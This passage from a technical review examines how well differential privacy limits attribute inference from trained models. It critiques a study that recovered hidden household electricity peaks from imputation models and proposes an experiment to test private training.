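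Tschantz and colleagues argue that both readings are useful. They discuss a neural network that other researchers had trained to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If those researchers had used DP, each participant would have known that their own photo hardly affected the network. But anyone with the network could still use it to predict a stranger's orientation from a photo. Someone deciding whether to take part needs the causal reading, under which refusing changes almost nothing. To stop the network from being created, a person who objects to it would have to persuade the other participants to refuse as well.

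The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about what counts as privacy. If a landlord finds out that a family is away every Friday, the effect on the family is the same whether or not this is called a privacy violation. The distinction does matter when choosing a remedy, because neither DP nor a right to withdraw one's data can stop an inference that never depended on that data.

### Attributes with only a few values

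The remaining gaps concern information that does come from the person. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a family was at home on a certain evening, and suppose a DP guarantee with a negligible δ covers a change from "yes" to "no". Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}\mid o)}{\Pr(\text{no}\mid o)}=\frac{\Pr(o\mid\text{yes})}{\Pr(o\mid\text{no})}\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})}\le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})}$$

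for any trained model o. The attacker's odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. The table converts this into the highest confidence an attacker can reach for an attribute that starts at even odds, for a rarer one, and for a random nine-digit number.

| ε | Yes-or-no attribute, 50% beforehand | Yes-or-no attribute, 5% beforehand | Nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 5.5% | 1.1 in a billion |
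| 1 | 73% | 13% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 2 | 88% | 28% | 7.4 in a billion |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 55 in a billion |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.4% | 3 in a million |

As with membership inference, an ε of 8 allows enough leakage to answer a yes-or-no question about a person, but far too little to find one number among a billion.

If the guarantee covers only adding or removing a record, changing a value in a record takes two steps, a removal and an addition. At a stated ε of 1, an attacker who starts with even odds between two values can then become up to 88% confident of the right one, instead of 73%.

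DP-SGD usually stays below these worst-case ceilings. Gomez and colleagues' image classifier has an ε of 8 and a μ of 1.57. If that μ covers a change of value, an attacker who starts from even odds would be right at most 78% of the time on average. If it covers only adding or removing a record, the limit is 94%. Both limits are below the worst-case ceiling of 99.97%, but most families would still worry about an attacker who could be right 94% of the time.

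### Attributes that appear in many records

All of this assumes that the attribute affects only one protected record. A peak at 7 p.m. on one Tuesday belongs to a single day, but electric heating shows up in every winter window, and a night shift in nearly every window of the year. A single household can supply thousands of windows. By the group privacy rule, an attribute that affects k records has an effective ε of up to k times the stated one. With a per-window ε of 0.1 and even prior odds, the attacker's confidence is limited to 52% for an attribute that affects one window, 73% for ten windows and 99.97% for 80.

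How well differential privacy protects a person's attributes can depend on how the developer divides the data into records. Kouam and colleagues point out that a mobility model can harm someone without storing a whole trajectory, since a single place or the link between two places may identify a person. In their data, each record holds one person's movements over three days, so a per-record guarantee would fully cover that person's home address, however many nights they spent there. If a developer split the same three days into overlapping windows, the address would appear in most of them, and the same ε would protect it much less.

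In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, emails and health care texts, with a DP guarantee for each sentence and an ε of 8, then tried to extract names and other personal details. Private training reduced the leakage considerably, but they could still extract about 3% of the details. A guarantee for one sentence does not cover a name that appears in many, and court judgments repeat the names of the people involved throughout.

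GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the 3% is mostly of historical interest, but the mismatch between the sentence and the person remains. The Llama 2 models that memorised most in Hu and colleagues' tests had likewise been trained on several records giving each fictional author's genre. Deleting duplicate texts helps with exact copies but not with electric heating, which never produces the same row of numbers twice.

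Protecting all of one person's data together removes this multiplication but requires more noise, as the table of privacy units for one household showed. It does not change the limits for yes-or-no attributes, since a user-level ε of 8 still allows an attacker to infer one with up to 99.97% confidence.

### Data that people enter into the finished model

DP training does not protect the readings that someone enters into the finished model. The seasonal baseline, which repeats the readings from 24 hours earlier, is an extreme case. It learns nothing from other customers, so as a trained model it has an ε of 0, the strongest possible guarantee. Yet anyone who sees its forecast for tomorrow learns exactly what the household used today.

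Several parties may be able to exploit this. The company that runs the model receives the full readings. A building manager or grid operator might receive only the forecasts. An attacker may already hold part of a person's data and enter it without that person's knowledge, as in Taleb and colleagues' attack on electricity peaks. Kouam and colleagues describe prompting a recommender system, trained on commuters' movements, with a person's known workplace. The system might then output the places that person usually visits after work, such as a medical clinic.

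Adding noise to the inputs can protect them, but the noise must be large. With Dwork and colleagues' original method from 2006, hiding whether one reading contains a peak of 2 kilowatt-hours, at an ε of 1, takes noise with an average size of 2 kilowatt-hours. That is several times what a typical home uses in half an hour, and it protects only one reading. Running the model on the customer's own device is usually a better defence against a company that might inspect the readings, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who already has them.

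### Separating training data from general patterns

If the recommender names the clinic, it may have memorised the person's movements, or it may have learned that many people who work in that street visit that clinic. DP limits memorisation of one person's data but still permits learning patterns shared by many people, so a test of a private model must be designed to distinguish the two.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, propose to do this with a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker faces someone from the training data or someone else from the same population. The attacker receives everything about this person except one attribute, can use the model, and guesses the attribute. The attribute advantage is

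$$\text{Adv}=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{member})-\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{non-member})$$

A general pattern works equally well on both groups and cancels out. Whatever is left must come from the training data.

DP limits the attribute advantage, which is the difference between an attack's success rate at guessing an attribute for members of the training data and its success rate for non-members. Any attribute attack can be turned into a membership attack that guesses the attribute and answers "member" if the guess is right. The new attack's true positive rate is the original attack's success rate on members, and its false positive rate is the original attack's success rate on non-members. The attribute advantage therefore equals the gap between the true and false positive rates, which DP already limits. Yeom and colleagues give the limit as e^ε − 1, which is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1 but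 is uninformative above an ε of about 0.7, where it exceeds 1. The exact inequalities for true and false positive rates give tighter limits of 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1.

The proof assumes independent records, so for a household's attributes the record has to be the whole household and not a window.

A small advantage does not mean that an attack fails. Yeom and colleagues analyse a model with normally distributed errors and a yes-or-no attribute at even odds, where the attacker knows the true outcome and picks the attribute value that makes the model's error smaller. If the attribute shifts the prediction by τ and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the guess is right with probability

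$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Say an electric car adds 1 kilowatt-hour to a forecast, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for training households and 1 for others. The attacker is right about 84% of the time for members and 69% for non-members, an advantage of 0.15. If the car added 10 kilowatt-hours, the attacker would be right almost every time for both groups and the advantage would be zero. Everybody's car would be exposed, with no contribution from memorisation.

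Their experiments used ridge regression and decision trees. In the records of 4,819 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, they tried to infer a genetic variant that affects the dose. The attack's advantage grew as the models overfitted more, but stayed below that of a membership attack on the same models. An indirect attack did better than the direct one. It filled in each possible variant, ran a membership attack on the completed record, and kept the variant that made the record look like a member of the training data. On film ratings from 2,416 Netflix users, none of the attacks could effectively infer whether someone had rated a particular film.

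Attribute advantage leaves out one question that matters to the public, namely what the model adds for an attacker who could have guessed anyway. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, answer it with a second baseline. An imputation attacker has no access to the model and trains a small network on some similar records to fill in the missing attribute. Putting the two comparisons together,

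$$A_{\text{member}}-A_{\text{no model}}=(A_{\text{member}}-A_{\text{non-member}})+(A_{\text{non-member}}-A_{\text{no model}})$$

where each A is an attacker's success rate. DP limits the first bracket on the right. The second is what the model teaches about people in general, and record-level DP sets no limit on it.

Jayaraman and Evans trained networks on 50,000 records at a time from Texas hospitals and from the US census. From 10,000 people in the training data, the attacker then picked the 100 who seemed most likely to have a certain attribute. For the hospital data the attribute was Hispanic ethnicity, which applied to about 28% of patients, so random picks would be right at that same rate. The table shows the share of picks that were correct. The attacks with access to the model also use imputation.

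| Similar records the attacker has | No model | Black-box access | White-box access | White-box access, private training (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% | 57% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% | 52% |

An attacker who already has plenty of similar data gains almost nothing from the model. Most earlier attribute attacks assumed such an attacker, and when Jayaraman and Evans re-ran several of them, the attacks did no better overall than imputation, which predicts the attribute without using the model. But white-box access helps considerably when the attacker has little data. The white-box attack finds the ten neurons whose activity correlates best with the attribute and uses them to detect it.

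Private training did not weaken the white-box attack, although it cut the hospital model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%. On the census data, where the attack tried to identify people recorded as Asian, the model's accuracy stayed at 86% and the attack improved slightly, from 85% to 88% with 5,000 records. The neurons had become more closely correlated with the attribute, and Jayaraman and Evans think the noise of private training may have caused this.

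They also ran the attack on people outside the private model's training data. On the hospital records, the attack using only the neurons picked correctly 49% of the time for members and 48% for non-members, an advantage of 0.01 by Yeom and colleagues' definition. The same attack gained 0.22 over imputation from 50 records. Nearly all of what this attacker learned therefore seems to come from general patterns.

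The gain of 0.22 overstates the attack's advantage, because imputation from 50 records did worse than picking at random. The gain over random picks is 0.18. On the census data, imputation did better with 50 records (55%) than with 500 (25%), which suggests that the baseline was unstable and that a better imputation method would have narrowed the gap.

The gap of 0.01 between members and non-members is within the 0.46 that the proof allows at ε = 1, but it does not show that DP kept the gap small. Jayaraman and Evans do not report the gap for models trained without DP, and it may have been small there too. One version of the attack, which multiplies the neurons' signal by the imputed probability, did show a larger gap under DP, with 62% for members and 55% for non-members.

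Another test supports this. Using the hospital data, the researchers retrained an ordinary model without the roughly 39 Hispanic patients per run whom the white-box attack had exposed but imputation had missed. About 23 of them were still exposed, and about 11 other patients were newly exposed. So most of these patients could not have protected themselves by withdrawing. Without a control run, we can't tell whether the other 16 or so escaped because their records were removed or because any retraining changes which patients are exposed.

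The strongest evidence that DP limits the memorised part comes from the proof and from the canary tests on text, where private training reduced exposure to about the level of chance. For attributes of people in time series, a good test would measure an attacker's success rate on members, on non-members, and without access to the model.

### Guarantees aimed at attributes

Some researchers have tried to protect the attribute itself. Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced the main framework in *Pufferfish* (2012). The developer has to specify three things: a list of secrets, such as "the family was at home at 3 p.m."; the pairs of secrets that an attacker should not be able to tell apart; and a set of assumptions about how the data arose, each of which describes what some attacker might believe. A procedure M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every such pair s and s′ and every assumption θ,

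$$\Pr(M(X)=o\mid s,\theta)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(M(X)=o\mid s',\theta)$$

Unlike DP, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's Pufferfish framework allows everything correlated with the secret to vary along with it. Its limit on the attacker's odds therefore covers what can be inferred from neighbouring readings and other people's records. DP is roughly the special case in which every detail of a record is secret and records are independent. Pufferfish protects only against attackers whose beliefs are on a specified list. Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept this openly, and Tschantz and colleagues quote their statement that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth".

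Pufferfish can even limit what the insurer in the smoking example learns about the customer. To do this, the developer lists the customer's cancer as a secret and includes among the attackers an insurer who does not yet know whether smoking causes cancer. The study then could not be allowed to settle that question, because it raised the customer's odds of cancer from 0.099 to 0.19, a factor of about 1.9, and an ε of 0.5 permits a factor of only 1.65. An insurer who already believes that smoking causes cancer would not create this problem, because that insurer would learn nothing new from the study.

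For several years, developers had no general method for achieving this guarantee. Song, Wang and Chaudhuri introduced two in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2017). One of them, the Wasserstein mechanism, works for any set of assumptions. It measures how far the distribution of the true answer has to shift when one secret replaces the other, finds the largest shift across all pairs of secrets and all assumptions, and adds noise in proportion to it. Computing this shift is often impractical.

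Their Markov quilt mechanism is faster and suits time series. Suppose a company publishes the number of hours a household was occupied in a 30-day month, or 720 hourly readings, and wants to hide whether anyone was home in any particular hour. Assume that in each hour the household switches between "home" and "away" with a probability of 10%. The mechanism picks one reading on each side of the secret hour, and everything beyond those two adds nothing once they are known. It treats the m readings between them as if all of them might change, and calculates how much the two boundary readings still reveal, e. The noise then has an average size of

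$$\frac{m}{\varepsilon-e}$$

With ε = 1, the best choice is to go 12 hours out on each side, which makes m 23 and e about 0.28. The noise averages 32 hours.

| Method, at ε = 1 | Average noise (hours out of 720) |
|---|---|
| Event-level DP, ignoring correlation | 1 |
| Markov quilt, 10% chance of switching per hour | 32 |
| Markov quilt, 2% chance of switching per hour | 180 |
| Group privacy for the whole month | 720 |

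The quilt mechanism adds little enough noise to keep the statistic usable, provided that the household's habits change fast enough. Protecting people who stay in or out for days at a time takes almost six times as much noise, and a company that cannot rule out such people has to use the larger amount for everyone. If the true habits change more slowly than any the company considered, the guarantee fails without warning. Song and colleagues tested the mechanism on records of physical activity and household electricity use, publishing frequencies of activities and power levels, and it needed far less noise than group privacy. Protecting a trained forecasting model this way is much harder, because the developer would have to bound how much each secret shifts the distribution of all the weights.

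*Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) builds on Pufferfish to protect population patterns. Its guarantee keeps a release from revealing a property of the whole dataset, such as a hospital's mortality rate, or a parameter of the population behind it. Despite the name, it does not hide any one person's attribute from an attacker who already knows the pattern.

Their methods need a model of how the sensitive attribute relates to everything the company publishes. One of them assumes that the published answer follows a bell curve for any given value of the attribute. Their effect on accuracy also differs from that of DP. A company might publish the average daily consumption of 10,000 homes and want to hide whether 20% or 60% of them have electric heating, which adds 10 kilowatt-hours a day. The average differs by 4 kilowatt-hours between the two cases, so hiding the heating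 takes noise of about 4 kilowatt-hours at ε = 1. Under DP, noise of 0.005 kilowatt-hours would be enough if no home uses more than 50 kilowatt-hours. With a million homes, the DP noise would fall to 0.00005, but the noise that hides the heating would stay at about 4, because the two averages would still differ by 4 and more data would make that difference clearer.

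## A test case: recovering hidden electricity peaks from imputation models

Taleb and colleagues tested attribute inference on models that fill gaps in electricity readings. Models trained on a household's data recovered far more of its hidden consumption peaks than similar models trained on other households' data. The researchers did not train any models with differential privacy (DP), so they did not test whether it would reduce this leakage.

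### Why consumption peaks are sensitive

A peak usually means somebody has switched something on. The French data protection authority, CNIL (2023), warns that readings taken every ten minutes can show when people get up, go to bed and leave the house and, under some conditions, how many people live there and how much hot water they use. CNIL (2020) made a similar point about hourly and half-hourly readings.

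Finer readings can also reveal which appliances are in use. In *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (2026), an attack using only a home's total consumption detected the kettle with an F1 score of 0.95 and the microwave with 0.96. The data came from UK-DALE, a British dataset recorded every few seconds. Half-hourly readings hide much of this detail. A three-kilowatt kettle that boils for three minutes adds only 0.15 kilowatt-hours to the half-hour's total, though even that may show that someone was awake.

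Such data have already been used against residents of Sacramento, California. For more than a decade, the public utility and the police searched thousands of people's smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing, without suspecting anyone in particular. A court has ordered the programme to end, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the petitioners.

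An imputation model could reveal electricity readings that a household has withheld. Suppose a family gives an energy adviser a month of readings but deletes those from one evening. If the adviser can query a model trained on the complete month, they may recover the deleted readings.

### The membership test

Taleb and colleagues mainly used the London smart-meter data, with about one series per household and a month of half-hourly readings in each series. They tested three attention-based networks on electricity data: a standard transformer, iTransformer and SAITS, which was designed for imputation. Attention lets a network weigh all parts of its input against each other. They also tested an autoencoder, which compresses a series and then reconstructs it, on readings from 1,479 buildings around the world.

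Their membership attack requires the household's true readings and has four steps:

1. Hide one day, or 48 readings, at a random position in the series.
2. Let the target model fill the gap, and do the same with a reference model of similar accuracy that never trained on the private series.
3. Compare each result with the true readings using dynamic time warping, which aligns two curves before measuring the distance between them. A peak that comes half an hour late then costs little.
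4. Divide the target's error by the reference model's error, and flag the series as a member if the ratio is low.

Dividing the target model's error by the reference model's removes much of the effect of ordinary predictability. Suppose both models have an error of 5 on a household with regular habits, while on an irregular household the target has an error of 12 and the reference model 20. An attacker who looked only at the target's error would suspect the regular household. Comparing the ratios, which are 1 and 0.6, would lead the attacker to correctly suspect the irregular one.

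The researchers tested models trained from scratch and models pretrained on public series and then fine-tuned on private ones. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing.

| Model | From scratch, target's error only | From scratch, ratio | Fine-tuned, target's error only | Fine-tuned, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAITS | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Transformer | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
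| iTransformer | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Autoencoder | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

A developer who tested only the target's error would have found almost no leakage. The usual check for overfitting also gives little warning, since SAITS trained from scratch had a mean absolute error of 0.175 on training series and 0.20 on others.

Fine-tuned models are probably easier to attack because the reference model closely matches the target's starting point, so most differences between the two models come from the private data. Such an attack is a realistic threat when a company fine-tunes a model that anyone can download.

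At a false positive rate of 10%, the ratio attack found 75% of the members for the fine-tuned SAITS and 26% for the version trained from scratch. But a 10% false positive rate is high. If an attacker tested the 1,113 private series along with 100,000 others, the attack on the fine-tuned model would correctly flag about 835 series and wrongly flag 10,000, a precision of about 8%.

The study also reports a "true positive rate" of 92% among the quarter of series with the strongest signal. This must be precision, because half of the tested series were members and a quarter of all series can contain at most half of those members. Random selection would give a precision of 50%. *A new membership inference attack that spots memorization* (Taleb, Gazeau and Laurent, 2025) explains this test and reports the same attack results for SAITS and the autoencoder, so the 2026 figures for these two models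 are not an independent replication.

The description of training from scratch contradicts itself. In one place, the target model trains only on private data, which has a different distribution from the public data. In another, it trains on both sets combined, after a random split that would give them the same distribution. The results therefore do not establish the researchers' suggestion that the attack works without access to similar data.

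### The peak test

In the attribute attack, the researchers hide 12 hours of readings (24 in total) from the attacker, and the model fills them in from the rest of the month. A peak detector then searches the reconstructed stretch for local maxima that stand out at several time scales. The researchers repeat this for consecutive 12-hour stretches across the month, using the three attention-based models.

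The test scores each hidden reading separately. A reading counts as a real peak if it lies within one hour (two time steps) of a peak in the true data, and as an inferred peak if it lies within one hour of a peak in the reconstruction. The baseline is a model with the same architecture and settings, trained on other series.

| Model | Precision, trained on these series | Precision, trained on others | Recall, trained on these series | Recall, trained on others |
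|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| SAITS | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| iTransformer | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

We can split each result into a baseline, which a model reaches without training on these series, and an excess, which comes with training on them. For SAITS, the recall of 0.90 splits into a baseline of 0.55 and an excess of 0.35. The excess in precision is 35 percentage points for all three models. The standard transformer has the largest excess in recall, at 39 points. Taleb and colleagues conclude that iTransformer leaks most, but it has only the highest totals, not the largest excess.

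The baseline models may do little better than chance. A single peak can make five readings count as near a peak, its own and two on each side. With two well-separated peaks, 10 of the 24 hidden readings would count, so an attacker who picked readings at random would have a precision of 0.42, about what the baseline models achieved. The attacker could also reach a recall of 0.55 by picking 55% of all readings at random. The study does not report how many readings were near a peak, so we can't tell how much the baseline models inferred from general patterns and the visible readings. If two peaks per stretch is typical, a precision of 0.75 to 0.80 would be well above chance.

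The choice of series probably inflates the excess. The researchers ran the peak test on series for which the membership attack had succeeded, meaning those where the target had already filled a hidden day much better than its reference model. The target would probably beat a similar model on other parts of the same series too, even if chance differences between the two models explained some of its lead. Applying the same selection to series outside the training data would show how much of the excess the selection explains. The paper is also unclear about the selection, because it later reports the same 78% precision for series in general.

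The excess is surprisingly large compared with the small difference in average error, possibly because the researchers measured average error by removing 20% of readings, while the peak test removes 12 hours in a row. Memorised data is less useful for filling a small gap when the readings on either side are available. The test would be more convincing with several training runs, since the study reports only how much the scores vary between parts of the month.

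### Picking out the most exposed households

Taleb and colleagues then ask whether an attacker can use the membership signal to identify which households are worth attacking. The attacker computes the ratio on the part of the series they already hold, then looks for peaks in a part they have not seen.

Precision was 10 to 15 percentage points higher for the quarter of series with the strongest signal than for all series, rising in one example from 78% to 90%. The conclusion gives a range of 87% to 92% for the selected series, the same range as recall in the main peak test. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the exact size of the gain less certain.

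The membership signal was also correlated with precision across series, but not clearly with recall.

| Model | Correlation with precision | p-value | Correlation with recall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.10 | 0.73 |
| SAITS | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| iTransformer | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

Judging by the p-values, each correlation rests on only about 12 to 16 data points, although the dataset contains thousands of series. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.57 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.08 to 0.84. The link between the two attacks is plausible, but its strength is very uncertain. The researchers correlated the signal with total precision, but using the excess over the baseline would have tested more directly whether memorisation explains the link.

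If the link holds, the membership attack would be useful to attackers even when they already know that a household was in the training data, because it would show them which of the model's answers to trust.

### Training for a hundred passes

The models were trained for 100 passes through the data without dropout, which makes memorisation more likely than in a model that processes each series once. Dropout alone might not have helped much, since it made no significant difference to memorisation of the planted number in Carlini and colleagues' text model, and the number of passes may matter more.

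Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, continued training several forecasting models on data containing planted copies of series. Most models became measurably better at forecasting the planted series after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, but Moirai showed no measurable improvement even after 320. They also examined rainfall records from the original training data of Chronos, which had probably processed each day of these records about once. Four membership scores could not distinguish these records from similar ones outside the training data.

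A large model that processed a household's data only once may therefore leak much less than the models in the peak test. A company that fine-tunes a model for many passes on data from a few thousand customers would be closer to Taleb and colleagues' set-up.

### What differential privacy could change

What follows is analysis based on the definition of DP, because the study contains no private model to measure.

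DP is not designed to remove the baseline, which comes from general patterns and from the readings that the attacker supplies as input. If the visible days show that a family cooks at seven, a model can use this to fill in the hidden evening without having trained on that family. DP training could reduce this part of the attack's success only by making the model worse at imputation, and more training data from other people could increase it.

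DP can limit the excess, provided the guarantee covers the whole series. In this study, each training example is one household's data for an entire month, so ordinary DP-SGD would protect the whole month.

Recall on one series is a number between 0 and 1, so DP limits its average in the same way as it limits the true positive rate of a membership attack. For a Gaussian DP value of μ,

$$\text{recall}_{\text{with}}\le\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\text{recall}_{\text{without}})+\mu\bigr)$$

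where "with" and "without" refer to private training runs that include or leave out this one series. The table applies the formula to a recall of 0.55 without the series, which is the SAITS baseline. It also shows the limit on membership inference.

| μ | Approximate ε at δ = 0.00001 | Highest recall of peaks | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 65% | 15% |
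| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 87% | 39% |
| 2 | 10 | 98% | 76% |
| Measured without DP | none | 90% | 75% (fine-tuned) |

With an ε of 10, the guarantee would allow as much leakage as Taleb and colleagues measured without privacy protection. With an ε of 0.9, it would reduce the largest possible excess in recall from 35 percentage points to about 10. These are upper bounds, and actual leakage could be much lower.

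The calculation also shows that the study's baseline doesn't quite suit a DP test, because Taleb and colleagues compare models trained on two entirely different sets of households, while the DP guarantee applies to training runs that differ in one household. If the private households share habits that the others don't, the target can learn those habits from the group, and the guarantee for one household would not remove the part of the excess that comes from them. Large differences of this kind are unlikely because the households were split at random.

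A guarantee for a single reading might not limit the excess much. Even a guarantee for all 12 hidden hours would not cover what the model learned from the household's other days. For example, a model might associate a household's unusual night-time consumption with its habit of cooking at 10 p.m., then use the visible nights to place a peak in the hidden evening. Only a guarantee for the household's whole series limits this kind of inference.

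Protecting whole series would probably reduce accuracy considerably with so few households. With 2,226 private series, batches of 64 and 100 passes, the approximation used earlier for households gives a noise multiplier of about 1.8 for a μ of 1. The ratio of noise to batch size is about 0.029, more than twice the ratio in the earlier example with 10,000 households. A μ of 0.25 would need a noise multiplier of almost 7. Fewer passes would allow less noise and might also reduce memorisation.

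### Existing work on private imputation

No published study appears to have measured peak recovery from imputation models trained with DP that protects whole series. The closest work, *DP-aware AdaLN-Zero* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), measures only accuracy. It trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into data step by step, to fill gaps and make forecasts for a single electricity meter.

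Ordinary training gave an imputation error of 0.584 (root mean square error on rescaled data). With DP-SGD, the error rose to 3.03 at a noise multiplier of 0.03 and 6.81 at 0.2. Unusual inputs, such as outliers or irregular gaps, can cause extreme gradients, and clipping these gradients shrinks everything the model could have learned from those examples. Huang and colleagues limited how strongly the inputs can affect the network's internal calculations, which reduced the two errors to 1.80 and 4.69.

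Even the improved private models had a negative R² for imputation, so filling every gap with the average reading would have been more accurate. Yet the noise was too small to give meaningful privacy. At a noise multiplier of 0.03, a single example can move the sum of the gradients by 33 times the standard deviation of the noise. Huang and colleagues report no ε and ran no attack. Their privacy unit is a one-week window, and because the data come from only one meter, protecting the whole household would require hiding the entire dataset.

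The high errors may partly reflect this model and dataset. On public data from electricity transformers, DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of 0.1 raised the imputation error from 0.31 to 0.78, a factor of about 2.5, compared with nearly 10 on the single meter. *Differentially Private Synthetic Voltage Phasor Release for Distribution Grids* (2026) also used DP-SGD for a gap-filling task on grid voltages and found that heavy noise made training converge slowly.

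### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use the London data with one record per household. Researchers would train 16 models without DP, 16 with clipping alone, and 16 with series-level guarantees at each of four ε values (about 10, 4, 2 and 1). Each household would have a 50% chance of being included in each model's training data, so about eight models in each setting would train on it. Researchers could then compare how well the models recover the same household's peaks with and without having trained on its data.

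They would need to report four results together for each setting:

- precision and recall on series in the training data;
- precision and recall on the same series when they were left out;
- precision and recall for a simple method with no trained model, such as copying the same hours from the previous day;
- imputation error on new households, both overall and at peaks.

The results should cover all households, show the most exposed quarter separately, and include how many readings lie near a real peak. The attacker should also adapt to private training. Noise and clipping may flatten the reconstructed peaks, so a detector tuned on ordinary models could miss peaks that a more sensitive one would find. For the membership attack, the reference models should have the same privacy settings as the target.

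Artificial peaks, like the canaries in text models, would make the baseline more certain. The researchers could add a peak at a random time to some training series, then hide the 12 hours around it. Neither general patterns nor the visible readings would predict that time, so recovering it more often than chance would be evidence of memorisation.

Reporting attack success without accuracy could be misleading, as these invented results show.

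| Training | Recall, members | Recall, non-members | Imputation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Private, model A | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Private, model B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The attack does worst against model B, but mainly because that model no longer fills gaps well. Model A has lost most of the excess but little accuracy, which is what successful DP would look like. If the difference between members and non-members stayed near 35 points at an ε of 1, it would exceed what the guarantee allows. The researchers would then have to look for an error in the training program or the accounting, or for households whose data appear in more than one record.
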